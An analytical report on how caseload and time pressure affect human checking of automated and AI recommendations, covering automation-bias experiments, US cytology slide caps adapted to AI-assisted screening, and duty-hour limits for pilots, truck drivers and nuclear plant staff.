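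All of these results are correlations. Clinicians who saw more reminders per visit may have had more complicated patients, and the analysis could adjust for this only roughly. Ignoring reminders may also cause repeats rather than result from them, because an ignored reminder can appear again at the next visit if the patient hasn't had the vaccine. Many of the overrides were probably right, since clinicians often have information about a patient that the software lacks.

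Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described similar behaviour, typically reporting that they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found that frequent false alerts led staff to ignore alarms, including ones that could have meant a patient was getting worse. On some wards, staff deliberately switched alarms off.

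Busy people may do whatever lets them get on with their work. If so, overload would lead to under-acceptance of alerts that interrupt a doctor, because the quickest response is to close them, and to over-acceptance of recommendations that take effect unless someone objects, because the quickest response is to let them through. This doesn't explain everything, since Sinaiko's busy operators took work back from the computer, which presumably required more effort. But it is a reason to look at which response a system makes easiest before predicting the effect of a heavier caseload.

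### Less time for each case

In a small experiment, five radiologists each reported on 12 abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and another 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and 16 of 60 at double speed, and four of the five did worse when reading faster. In an hour, a radiologist working at double speed also reads twice as many scans, so these rates would mean more than five times as many major misses.

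The researchers assigned scans to each speed at random, so the extra misses were probably due to the speed, but five people are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports Muroff and Berlin's criticism that many articles on this subject rest on a few radiologists reading a limited number of studies, which is acceptable for a pilot but not for conclusions about all radiologists. The experiment also hurried people beyond their own pace, and a radiologist who is naturally fast may be no less accurate than a slower colleague.

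Much more data comes from the US Patent Office, where examiners must grant an application unless they can state a reason to refuse it. Finding a reason often means searching earlier patents and publications, so an examiner who runs out of time is more likely to grant the patent. The hours allowed per application fall by roughly 10 to 15% with each promotion. For applications about artificial intelligence, an examiner at pay grade 7 had 45.1 hours and one at grade 14 had 23.4.

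Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions, using 1.4 million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. As examiners got less time, they searched less, made fewer rejections that depend on searching, and granted more patents. The clearest drop was in rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier sources.

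The promotions were not random, and promoted examiners also gained experience and, at the higher grades, worked with less supervision. But some pay rises came without any cut in review time, and examiners were not all promoted after the same number of years, which helped Frakes and Wasserman separate the effect of time from these other influences. The evidence that having less time led examiners to grant more patents is therefore fairly convincing. It is less certain that the additional patents were mistakes, because Frakes and Wasserman assume in the 2014 paper that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. In the version published in 2017, they report that the additional patents were of below-average quality, which supports that assumption.

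An application passes unless the examiner finds a reason to stop it, which closely resembles a workflow where an AI recommendation stands unless the reviewer objects. But these examiners had no machine recommending an answer, and they spent hours on each application, while a cytologist's review takes seconds.

### How hurry and advice could combine

Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes*, give a more precise idea of how hurrying affects decisions. They had 37 students and 19 pathologists judge whether single white blood cells were "blasts", cells associated with acute leukaemia. In some rounds, participants had five seconds and were told to be accurate. In others, they had one second and were told to be quick. In a third kind, a red dot before half of the images signalled that the next cell was probably a blast. Participants knew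 that the dot was right 65% of the time.

The researchers analysed the answers with the diffusion decision model, in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, here "blast" or "normal", and then gives that answer. Under time pressure, participants behaved as if the boundaries had moved closer together, so they settled for less evidence. The dot made them more inclined to answer "blast" from the outset, as if they had started closer to that boundary. Both effects appeared in pathologists as well as students. Trueblood and colleagues also mention a study in which cytologists who screened faster missed more abnormalities.

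The model implies that hurried people can follow advice more often even if they trust it no more than before. If an image is so ambiguous that the evidence favours neither answer, then

Chance of answering "blast" = z / a

where a is the distance between the boundaries and z is the distance from the "normal" boundary to the starting point. Suppose that a is 2 and a person without advice starts in the middle, at 1. If advice moves the starting point up by 0.2, the chance of answering "blast" is 1.2 / 2 = 60%. If hurry then reduces a to 1, the middle is 0.5, and the same shift gives 0.7 / 1 = 70%. This is only a prediction, and it assumes that hurry leaves the size of the shift unchanged. Trueblood and colleagues varied speed and advice in separate rounds, so they didn't test the two together.

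### Experiments with AI advice under time pressure

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) did combine them. They asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Participants first worked alone and, at least two weeks later, estimated again with a real AI model that was accurate on about half of the images. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

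An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a certain DNA test. Participants replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one after wrong advice in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%), both with and without the time limit. This rate can't be compared with the 28% in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel experiment, because the 280 include all the estimates where the AI was right or the participant was wrong to begin with.

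Participants did rely on the AI more when they were short of time. Their average weight of advice, on a version of the measure that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Wrong advice overturned a correct answer in 19 cases with the time limit and 19 without. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. That is plausible, but with so few cases and errors that varied widely, chance could easily produce a gap of 8 points.

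Relying on the AI was a reasonable strategy overall. The time limit raised participants' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points when they worked alone, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 when they had the AI. The AI may have made up for some of the lost time, though the experiment was too small to confirm this.

Other experiments conflict on whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that over-reliance rose marginally under time pressure when people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. But it also cites an experiment in which people with less time to reconsider usually relied on the AI less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a finding, possibly the same one, that people with more time to decide were more likely to change their first answer to the AI's.

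Whether people form their own answer before or after seeing the advice could explain this. If they already have an answer, hurrying makes them more likely to keep it because they have less time to reconsider. People who see the advice first need time to form an independent view, so they are more likely to accept the advice when hurried. In most workplaces where oversight matters, including laboratories that use the Genius gallery, people see the machine's output first.

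Extra time doesn't guarantee better checking. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who faced higher stakes thought for longer but tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong. The researchers set the stakes, but participants chose how long to think, so the experiment can't show that thinking longer caused the extra deference. Radiologists also adjust their pace to the AI's output. In German breast screening, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* found a median reading time of 16 seconds for examinations the AI tagged as normal and 30 seconds for those it left unclassified. The tagged examinations were probably easier, and spending less time on them is reasonable if the tags are right, but it also means less time spent on any cancer wrongly tagged as normal.

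Some researchers already treat it as established that time pressure increases reliance. *Offloading Score* (2026) gave people either one hour or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. It assumed that the one-hour group would rely on AI more and used this to check whether a new measure of reliance worked, so the experiment can't also be evidence that time pressure has this effect. Rosbach and colleagues, whose earlier work *Offloading Score* cites in support of the assumption, describe previous findings on time pressure as mixed.

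All of these experiments limited the time for single decisions or tasks. None varied how many AI recommendations a person had to review in a day, which is what a caseload limit would change.

### A gradual decline or a threshold?

No study here identifies a caseload or review time beyond which checking suddenly fails. Most couldn't have found one, because they compared only two levels, such as normal and double speed, which can't show whether the change between them is gradual or sudden. Ancker and colleagues' figure of 30% comes from a statistical model that assumes the same proportional drop for every extra reminder, so it couldn't reveal a threshold either. The patent data covers several levels of allotted time, and Frakes and Wasserman describe scrutiny that falls as the hours fall, which suggests a gradual decline.

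The studies of long watches come closest to giving a limit in minutes, but their figures partly reflect how the researchers divided the session. Mackworth counted misses in half-hour blocks, and the automation in the 1993 experiment changed every ten minutes. Later experiments with blurred images found a decline within five minutes.

Engineers who need a fatigue curve sometimes assume one instead of measuring it. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) presents a system that divides cases between a person and an AI. In its simulations, the person's performance improves during a warm-up, then declines along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. It also assumes that only the cases sent to the person are tiring, which would be wrong for anyone who also has to monitor the AI's cases. A workload cap derived from such a curve would be only as reliable as these assumptions.

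Arithmetic does provide one sharp limit. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which is about governing AI output where mistakes are costly, writes the condition for proper review as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs, L is the time a proper review takes and C is the reviewers' available time. In other words, utilisation can't exceed 100% if every case is to get a proper review. At a minute per case, that limit is 480 cases in an eight-hour day. But people can start to skimp long before they reach it, and the formula doesn't predict how many errors they will miss once they pass it.

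The number of errors a reviewer misses depends on the number of cases she reviews, V, the share of outputs that are wrong, p, and her error detection rate, d. She catches V × p × d errors and misses V × p × (1 − d). Suppose that 1% of outputs are wrong and that a reviewer with 480 cases a day detects 80% of the errors. On average, she catches 3.8 errors a day and misses about 1. Her employer then doubles her caseload to 960, and her detection rate falls to 50%. She now misses 4.8 errors a day, five times as many. But she also catches 4.8, so a manager who counts only the errors she catches will think her checking has improved.

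## What happened when a law capped machine-assisted screening decisions?

US cytology laboratories have worked under a daily cap on slides since the 1990s. Since 2003, regulators have had to adapt that cap to machines that choose which parts of a slide the cytologist looks at. The case shows that the effect of a cap depends heavily on what counts as one decision, though the same approach may or may not suit other kinds of work.

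### One hundred slides in eight hours

In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported on "Pap mills", laboratories that gave cytologists an incentive to rush through cervical smears. A pathologist interviewed in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) said that some laboratories paid by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. In 1988 Congress passed a law requiring the health secretary to limit the number of slides a person could examine. The regulation, published in 1992, allows each person up to 100 slides in 24 hours across all the laboratories where they work. They must take at least eight hours to examine 100, so someone who screens for only four hours may examine up to 50.

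The cap of 100 is meant as a maximum. A technical supervisor at the laboratory must set a personal limit for each cytologist, based on their performance, and review it at least every six months. The regulation also forbids laboratories from using the cap as a performance target.

*Cytology Workload Issues*, an FDA presentation (Gutierrez, 2016), attributes the 100-slide limit to expert consensus. Ann Moriarty, the pathologist in Paxton's article, said the original numbers were "just decided upon without any scientific backing". Reading 100 slides in eight hours allows 4.8 minutes per slide, and the FDA later used this pace to work out how to count machine-assisted slides.

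The cap also limits speed, because the allowance shrinks when a person works fewer hours. Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories for the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that a laboratory with one slide a year could in theory break the rule by screening it in four minutes. He had never known a laboratory to catch its own breaches. He found them with a calculator, because the laboratories' forms made it hard to compare slides with hours. After a breach, the laboratory has to rescreen everything the screener read that day, but the original results may have gone out long before.

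Bredt also estimated that 95 to 99% of cytologists had a personal limit equal to the maximum. Personal limits are the only part of the rule that depends on how well someone screens, and if he was right, they rarely restricted anyone more than the maximum already did.

Moriarty believes workload limits are one of the main reasons cytology has improved since 1988, which is plausible given the quotas they replaced. But she also credits other checks, such as re-reading patients' earlier slides, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the limits.

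### How the limit became 200

An advisory group concluded in 1999 that no single workload limit would suit all the screening machines then in development. In 2003 the government therefore left each manufacturer to state a maximum in the product's instructions, according to *Image-Assisted Cytology Workload Assessment and Measure* (2013) from the CDC, the US public health agency.

The first such machine, approved that year, was the ThinPrep Imaging System, which the Dallas laboratory used before it switched to AI. It selects 22 fields of view on each slide. If they all look normal, the cytologist can report the slide as negative without looking at the rest. Otherwise, the cytologist searches the entire slide, which is called a full review. The maximum was 200 slides a day, twice the limit for screening by hand. A competitor, FocalPoint, followed in 2008 with ten fields per slide and a maximum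 of 170 slides a day.

These numbers came from the manufacturers' trials. Faison (2012), in *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices*, explains the FDA's method. The trial teams recorded each cytologist's slides and hours every day. They excluded days of less than four hours and data from cytologists whose accuracy had fallen. They then took an hourly rate at the 85th to 90th percentile and multiplied it by eight hours, without allowing for breaks.

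Hardly anyone in the trials screened for eight hours a day. Elsheikh reports in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force* that six of the eight cytologists in the ThinPrep trial averaged between 4.2 and 6.1 hours. The highest daily average, 230 slides, is an eight-hour projection for someone who read about 121 slides in 4.2 hours. None of the 12 cytologists with reported data in the FocalPoint trial worked more than five hours. Projecting their output to eight hours assumes that they could have kept up the same pace and accuracy for the rest of the day.

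Screening was also faster in the trials than it would be in an ordinary laboratory, because cytologists could not look outside the selected fields and could do a full review only if something in those fields looked abnormal. These limits were justified, since extra checking would have made the machine look more accurate than it was, but they make the trials a poor guide to how long careful screening takes.

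The trials also did not count the time cytologists spend checking patients' histories and entering results. At 200 slides a day, a cytologist has 144 seconds per slide. Elsheikh estimates that handling the slide and using the laboratory's computer take 91 seconds, which leaves 53 seconds for the 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds each. At 100 slides a day, the cytologist would have 8.9 seconds per field.

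Faison defends extrapolating to eight hours as acceptable for setting an upper limit, but not for setting everyday productivity. This defence works only if laboratories don't treat the limit as a daily target. Moriarty had heard rumours of owners telling staff they couldn't leave until they had finished 200 slides, though she knew of no laboratory that did this.

### Counting a slide as a half, one or one and a half

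The manufacturers' instructions were unclear about what counted as a slide, but they implied that a slide counted once, whether the cytologist looked only at the fields or went on to search the whole slide. Faison points out that this is correct only if full reviews are no more common than they were in the trial, where 22% of slides needed one. Inspectors found that laboratories counted slides in different ways. *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* (Gagnon, 2012) reports that inspectors also found that both machines had problems with certain types of abnormal cells, which no counting method could fix.

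In July 2010 the FDA told all laboratories to use the same weights:

| What the cytologist examines | Counts as | Time this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Selected fields only | 0.5 slide | 2.4 minutes |
| Entire slide only | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
| Selected fields, then entire slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

The day's total may not exceed 100.

Faison shows where the weights came from. Suppose a cytologist gets through 200 slides in 480 minutes and fully reviews 22% of them, or 44. At 4.8 minutes each, the full reviews take about 211 minutes, which leaves 269 minutes for 200 sets of fields, or roughly 1.35 minutes per set. Looking at the fields therefore counts as 1.35 / 4.8 = 0.28 of a slide, and looking at the fields plus a full review counts as 1.28.

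The same weights reproduce FocalPoint's limit of 170 slides if 31% of slides need a full review, as they did in its trial. Faison takes this match as some support for the calculation. But both limits were extrapolated from short days, and the 4.8 minutes came from the original consensus number, not from timing anyone. The FDA then rounded the weights up to 0.5 and 1.5, which Faison describes as simpler and safer.

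The rounding made a large difference. If f is the share of slides that need a full review, the average slide counts as 0.5 + f, so the most slides a cytologist can read in a day is

N = 100 / (0.5 + f)

At the trial's full-review rate of 22%, a cytologist can screen at most 138 slides (100 / 0.72). At FocalPoint's 31%, the maximum is 123. A cytologist can reach 200 only by never doing a full review. The FDA had cut the practical limit by nearly a third while leaving the official limit at 100.

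Unfortunately, the formula also lets a cytologist who is under pressure to read more slides stay within the cap by doing fewer full reviews. Skipping one full review frees enough of the allowance for two more slides, if the cytologist looks only at the fields the machine selected. Counting a full review as extra work is reasonable because it takes extra time, but it is also the step in which the cytologist looks beyond those fields.

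### Three cytologists speed up

In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) tested what happens when cytologists work faster. Three cytologists at an Indianapolis laboratory, with 2.5 to 18.5 years of experience, gave up their other duties for eight weeks. They screened at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three more. For the last two weeks, the researchers asked them to go about 15% faster still, but stressed that this was not a quota. Colleagues re-read all 9,667 slides.

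| | Usual pace | Fastest pace |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides given a full review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Missed slides, as a share of those called abnormal | 3.8% | 7.0% |
| Slides per day under the 2010 count | 66 | 83 |

The last row, calculated from the others, shows that the fastest pace was well within the cap of 100. It was also just within the 84 that the rule would allow for the 6.7 hours a day the cytologists spent screening. If the higher miss rate was real, the cap would have permitted the pace at which it occurred.

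The count also understates how much they sped up. They read 35% more slides, but their total under the 2010 count rose by only 26%, because they did full reviews less often.

The rise in misses, from 11 slides at the usual pace to 21 at the fastest, could be due to chance. The reported P value is .08, just above the usual .05 cutoff for statistical significance. Elsheikh and colleagues argue that re-reading catches only about 30% of misses, so they tripled the numbers and got a P value below .01. Tripling may give a better estimate of how many slides the cytologists missed, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence, because the researchers still observed only 32 misses.

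The paper's counts of abnormal slides are also inconsistent. For the fastest period, the three cytologists' individual counts add up to 267, but the combined results give 300. Neither number is 8.3% of the 3,107 slides they read in that period, since 267 is 8.6% and 300 is 9.7%. If 267 is right, a standard test gives P values of about .02 for the fall in abnormal findings and .04 for the rise in misses. If 300 is right, the P values are about .33 and .08, and chance could explain both changes.

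There is better evidence that the cytologists checked less. The drop in full reviews is too large to be explained by chance, and it matches what they said in interviews afterwards. The laboratory normally encouraged them to look just outside the selected fields, but they had stopped doing so, and they had ignored subtle signs that would usually have prompted a full review. They avoided showing difficult slides to colleagues because it took too long. Occasionally, they could not tell whether the yeast they had noticed was on the current slide or one from two slides earlier. Two used timers to keep up their pace.

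They also seem to have become more reluctant to call a slide abnormal, or, in signal detection terms, to have raised their criterion. Of the slides they judged to have atypical cells, the mildest abnormal category, 58.6% tested positive for high-risk types of human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical cancer, up from 47.6%. This rise would be expected if they had begun to pass the more doubtful slides as normal.

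The cytologists all went through the three periods in the same order, so something other than pace may have changed between periods. They also knew that colleagues would re-read every slide, which may have made them less careful. Two weeks may have been too short to adapt to the fastest pace, although all three said they could not keep it up routinely. They felt guilty about thinking less about the patients, and described the experience as mentally abusive. The researchers had told them there was no quota, but the cytologists still set themselves one. Banning the use of the cap as a target may therefore not be enough to stop people from treating it as one.

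A second small study, by Levi and colleagues, used the same design with three cytologists and FocalPoint. Elsheikh, a co-author, reports that the cytologists went from reading 76.7 slides a day to 114.1, a 49% increase, while the share they reviewed in full fell from 38% to 19%. Under the 2010 count, their workload rose by only 17%, from 67 to 79. Abnormal findings fell from 15.5% to 10.5%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance.

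### Seventy a day and seven hours

In 2011 a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology, chaired by Elsheikh, recommended a lower limit, a laboratory average of no more than 70 slides per cytologist per day under the 2010 count. It also recommended that nobody screen cervical slides for more than seven hours a day, and that an eight-hour shift include a lunch break and two shorter breaks away from the microscope. Several other professional societies endorsed the advice.

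Elsheikh (2015) explains that the 70 is an average for the whole laboratory, because some people and some slides are faster than others, although it is sometimes described as a personal maximum. In his example, 20% of slides need a full review. Eighty slides counted as 0.5 each and 20 counted as 1.5 each add up to 70, so the cytologist has read 100 slides. In that example, the society's advice restores the original cap of 100 slides, even though a machine now chooses where to look.

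The task force also recommended that laboratories fully review at least 15% of slides or twice their rate of abnormal findings, whichever is greater. A laboratory that followed this rule could not keep adding slides by dropping full reviews, as the FDA's count allowed. In the FocalPoint study, 10.5% of slides were abnormal at the fastest pace, so the minimum would have been 21%, slightly more than the 19% the cytologists reviewed in full.

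Apart from the two small studies, the main support for 70 is a review that Elsheikh wrote with Andrew Renshaw, which compared studies of the ThinPrep imager with studies of screening by hand. Counting every slide as one, they found that workload made no difference to accuracy below 60 slides a day. Between 60 and 103, the imager helped cytologists find more of the most serious abnormalities. Above 103, that advantage disappeared. This suggests that a laboratory can use the imager to improve either accuracy or speed. But the laboratories in these studies may have differed in other ways, and the evidence would be more convincing if Elsheikh had not been involved in both of the small studies, the review and the task force.

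Few laboratories seem to have been near the old limit of 200 slides. In a survey of 31 laboratories that Elsheikh describes, 88% of those outside hospitals averaged no more than 120 slides per cytologist, and no hospital laboratory averaged more than 100. But the large commercial laboratories, where the pressure for speed may be greatest, hardly took part.

The government did not adopt the lower number. In 2012 its advisory committee supported using data from working laboratories to test whether the maximum was appropriate, and discouraged treating it as a target. In *Automated Cytology Workload*, a consultant's comment to the committee, Gill (2012) argued that almost any lower limit would be an improvement but that changing the number would not be enough. In 2013 CDC acknowledged that there were still no data to support standards for counting slides, and planned to time cytologists at work.

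### A different count for each cytologist

By 2016 the CDC had timed 102 cytologists. Gutierrez reports a median time of close to 4.8 minutes per slide for slides they searched entirely by hand. At that pace, a cytologist working eight hours without a break would finish about 100 slides, so the experts who originally set the limit at 100 had evidently chosen a number near the typical pace. But half of the times were longer, and Gutierrez notes that basing the limit on the slower 75th percentile could mean lowering it.

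Gutierrez proposed giving each cytologist their own weights. Each cytologist would start with weights based on the median times, which the imaging system would then update from their performance over the previous two to four weeks. The system would also keep the count automatically. The proposal would remove the paperwork Bredt complained about and avoid holding a slow, careful reader to an average pace.

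People could raise their own limit by rushing. Suppose a cytologist normally takes 2.4 minutes to look at the fields, which gives a weight of 0.5 and a maximum of 200. If she hurries and takes 1.5 minutes, her weight falls to 1.5 / 4.8 = 0.31 and her maximum rises to 320. Utilisation calculated from computer logs has the same problem. Gutierrez suggested keeping the weights within a range, such as the 25th to 75th percentile of the CDC's times, which would limit the effect but not remove it. A safer version would let the weights fall only if the cytologist's error rate stayed low.

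### The same weights for an AI gallery

When the FDA authorised the Genius AI system in 2024, it kept the fixed weights for counting workload. Reviewing a gallery counts as half a slide, and reviewing both the gallery and the full glass slide counts as one and a half. The label, Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), therefore allows up to 200 cases a day if none needs a full review. The stated reason is that screening took less time without affecting diagnostic performance.

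The half-slide weight is stricter than one based only on the system's speed. In its original calculation for the older machines, the FDA set the weight in proportion to review time. If it had done the same here, using the 64.8 seconds that cytologists in Dallas averaged per gallery, a gallery would count as about 0.23 of a slide, and the daily limit would be 444.

The evidence that fast review does no harm comes from the authorisation trial, in which the FDA compared the review times and accuracy of 12 cytologists. Their median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per case, and the faster cytologists were no more likely to miss an abnormality. The fastest caught 92.3% of abnormal cases, while the slowest caught 98.0% but also flagged 27% of normal cases.

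This doesn't contradict the Indianapolis study, because the trial compared people who worked at different speeds, while in Indianapolis the same people were made to go faster. The trial also poorly represented a routine day, because more than a third of its cases were abnormal, compared with fewer than one in ten in Dallas.

It is unclear whether the cap's speed limit, when applied to the new system, counts only the time spent looking at cases or the whole shift. Two hundred cases in eight hours is 25 an hour, or 144 seconds per case, and 11 of the 12 cytologists in the trial had a median time below that. At the average pace in Dallas, a cytologist who worked without pausing would review 55 cases an hour. That is more than twice the permitted rate if only the time spent looking at cases counts, but if the whole shift counts, the cytologist could review all 200 in 3.6 hours and still comply.

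The Dallas laboratory appears to have been far below the daily cap. Its average after the switch, 94.7 cases per cytologist, counts as about 47 toward the cap if nobody did a full review. Even the newer cytologist whose caseload doubled to 122.5 a day would count as only 61. These are minimum figures, because the records don't show which cases cytologists read with the AI and which on glass. But the software, not the law, seems to have determined how much the caseload grew.

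Weatherhead and colleagues, who include an employee of the manufacturer, conclude that the higher caseload did not compromise diagnostic performance, but their data can't establish that. The share of negative results fell from 93.8% to 91.8%, so the laboratory reported more abnormalities, though the additional ones could be real disease or false alarms. The study did not compare the diagnoses with biopsies or include an independent count of missed abnormalities.

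The laboratory's earlier timing study gives some reason to suspect false alarms. Murphy and colleagues had staff read 1,500 cases with both systems. Staff called 10.0% of the cases abnormal with the AI and 6.3% with the older imager, while 5.8%, or 87 cases, had originally been diagnosed as abnormal. They recognised 74 of those 87 cases with the AI and 66 with the imager, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the extra abnormal calls with the AI were therefore on cases originally diagnosed as normal. Some of those original diagnoses may have been wrong, but Murphy and colleagues didn't check.

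More abnormal calls also mean more work for pathologists. In Dallas, the average daily caseload per pathologist nearly doubled after the switch, from 24.5 to 47.3, partly because fewer pathologists were working each day. The federal cap applies to pathologists when they are the first to read a slide but not when they confirm a cytologist's finding, so it doesn't limit this added work.

### New York's proposed revision

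States can set stricter limits than the federal one. In 2010, according to Paxton, California had a cap of 80 cervical slides a day. New York also has a cap of 80, but a laboratory director can approve up to 96 for an experienced cytologist with a good record who reads only cervical slides.

New York now seems ready to raise its limit to the federal maximum. In August 2026 it published proposed changes in the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026). The changes replace "eighty (80)" with "one hundred (100)" and delete the rule about approving up to 96, which would no longer have a purpose. They also renumber the paragraphs as if the separate limit for a mix of cervical and other slides were gone. With the FDA's weights and full reviews of 22% of slides, a cytologist could read 138 slides a day instead of 111.

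The proposal is stricter about hours. A cytologist would have to examine slides for eight hours, not just work an eight-hour day, to reach the full 100. New York's guidance already excludes breaks and other duties when it calculates the allowance for a shorter day, but the proposal would write this into the standard. A cytologist who followed the professional society's advice and stopped after seven hours would have a limit of 87.

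## How do duty-hour rules arrive at their numbers?

Limits on working hours are far more common than caps on the number of cases, such as the cap for cytologists, and the agencies that set hour limits have to explain their numbers in public. US rules for airline pilots, truck drivers and nuclear plant staff show how much these numbers depend on sleep research and how much on accident data, bargaining or cost.

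### Current limits in three industries

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the limits for pilots, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) those for truck drivers, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) those for nuclear plant staff. The pilot limits below are for passenger flights without a relief crew. The daily duty limits come from eCFR's *Table B to Part 117*, the cumulative limits from eCFR's *Cumulative limitations*, and the rest from a copy of the rule published by ALPA, the pilots' union. J. J. Keller's *Maximum driving time for property-carrying vehicles* (2026) lists the truck limits, and eCFR's *Work hours* lists the nuclear ones.

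| | Airline pilots | Truck drivers | Nuclear plant staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | 8 or 9 hours of flying, depending on start time | 11 hours of driving | No separate limit |
| Working day | 9 hours of duty for starts before 4 a.m., up to 14 for starts from 7 a.m. to noon | No driving more than 14 hours after coming on duty | 16 hours in any 24, and 26 in any 48 |
| Rest between shifts | 10 hours, with 8 available for sleep | 10 hours | 10 hours, or 8 when a crew changes schedule |
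| Week | 60 hours of duty in 7 days | No driving after 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 in 8 | 72 hours in 7 days |
| Longer periods | 190 hours of duty and 100 of flying in 28 days; 1,000 of flying in a year | None | Average of 54 hours a week over up to six weeks, or a minimum number of days off |
| Longer breaks | 30 hours in every 7 days | 34 hours off restarts the weekly count | 34 hours in every 9 days |

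A trucker who reaches a driving limit may still load or do paperwork. For pilots and nuclear staff, the limits cover other work too.

### Bargaining over pilots' hours

In February 2009 a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people, and Congress later ordered the FAA to write new limits. The old rules effectively let pilots work up to 16 hours a day, even overnight. The FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012) explains how the agency chose the new numbers.

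The limit on flying time has the most direct support from accident data. The FAA cites studies of national accident rates in which the risk in the 12th hour of a shift was more than double the risk in the 8th. Cargo airlines countered with an analysis of aviation data that found no increase before the 15th hour. The FAA preferred the national figures because they cover far more accidents, although they aren't specific to pilots. Even if they apply to pilots, there is no obvious reason to set the limit at 8 or 9 hours, since a doubling over four hours means that risk rises by about 19% an hour. The FAA probably started from eight hours because the old rules already limited most pilots to that much flying.

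Bargaining played a larger part in setting the limits on duty time. The FAA started from a proposal by the union members of its advisory committee, who had drawn on British and European rules. The regional airlines then asked Washington State University to test the proposal with two fatigue models. The results suggested that the morning limits were stricter than necessary, so the FAA raised them to the industry's figures. Charter airlines asked for 14-hour days, and the FAA agreed for pilots who start between 7 a.m. and noon and make no more than two flights.

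Two sleep scientists, Gregory Belenky and Curtis Graeber, objected that "there is no scientific basis" for the way the limits vary with start time. The FAA replied that people perform much worse in the early hours of the morning, which is well established. That supports a lower limit at night, but it doesn't show whether the limit should be 9 hours or the 11 that Britain allowed for a single night flight. The table's limits also change abruptly at certain start times. A pilot with up to four flights may work 10 hours after starting at 4:59 a.m., but 12 after starting at 5:00. One pilots' union suggested a formula to smooth out such jumps, but the FAA thought it would be too complex.

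The FAA decided which airlines to cover based on cost. It estimated that the passenger rule would cost $390 million over about a decade and bring $376 million in benefits in its main estimate, and it relied on benefits it hadn't quantified to make up the difference. For cargo airlines, it estimated that the rule would cost $306 million, while preventing a fatal crash would be worth at most $33 million because so few people are on board. It therefore made the limits voluntary for cargo airlines, even though cargo pilots are just as tired at 4 a.m. as other pilots and the FAA itself called the causes of fatigue universal.

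The agency had also wanted airlines to assess whether each pilot was fit to fly, but it dropped the idea because there was no objective standard. Instead, pilots must state in writing before each flight that they are fit for duty, even though tired people are poor judges of their own fatigue. Hours are a crude measure of fatigue, but an inspector can check them.

### Ten or eleven hours at the wheel

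In 2010 FMCSA proposed cutting truckers' driving limit from 11 hours to 10. *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2011) explains why the agency kept the 11-hour limit. Studies generally showed that crash risk rises with hours worked, but the data could not distinguish the risk of one hour from that of the next. A 10-hour limit might have saved more lives, but the 11-hour limit had higher net benefits in most of the agency's calculations.

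According to GAO's *Hours of Service of Drivers*, FMCSA calculated in 2008 that cutting the driving limit to 10 hours and ending the 34-hour restart would cost the industry $2,443 million a year and prevent crashes worth $214 million. The estimate covers both changes together, so it doesn't give the cost of removing the 11th hour alone.

If regulators can't detect differences in risk between one hour and the next, the evidence will tend to favour whichever limit is already in force. Someone who wanted to raise the limit from 11 hours to 12 could argue that the extra hour was no more dangerous than the one before, and someone else could then make the same argument for 13. Longer days usually save money, so cost doesn't provide a stopping point either.

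The 2011 rule tightened the restart. Drivers could use it only once a week, and it had to include two periods from 1 a.m. to 5 a.m. Congress suspended these conditions in 2014, and the government later removed them. FMCSA is now preparing to test more flexible rules. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026) describes two trials planned for 2027, in which drivers could pause the 14-hour clock or split their rest in new ways. Garner-Bunch's *Rethinking the clock* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency published its plans for collecting data from the drivers.

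### Nuclear limits from 1982

The nuclear limits are older, dating from June 1982, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Staff Working Hours*. The commission advised plants to limit staff to 16 hours of work in 24 hours, 24 in 48 and 72 in a week. In its guidance, the NRC describes the present rule as incorporating these guidelines "with limited modifications". The limit for a 48-hour period is now 26 hours, which leaves room for two 12-hour shifts and two hours of overtime. Plants have worked to much the same limits for over 40 years, which suggests that the limits are practical but doesn't show that they are safe.

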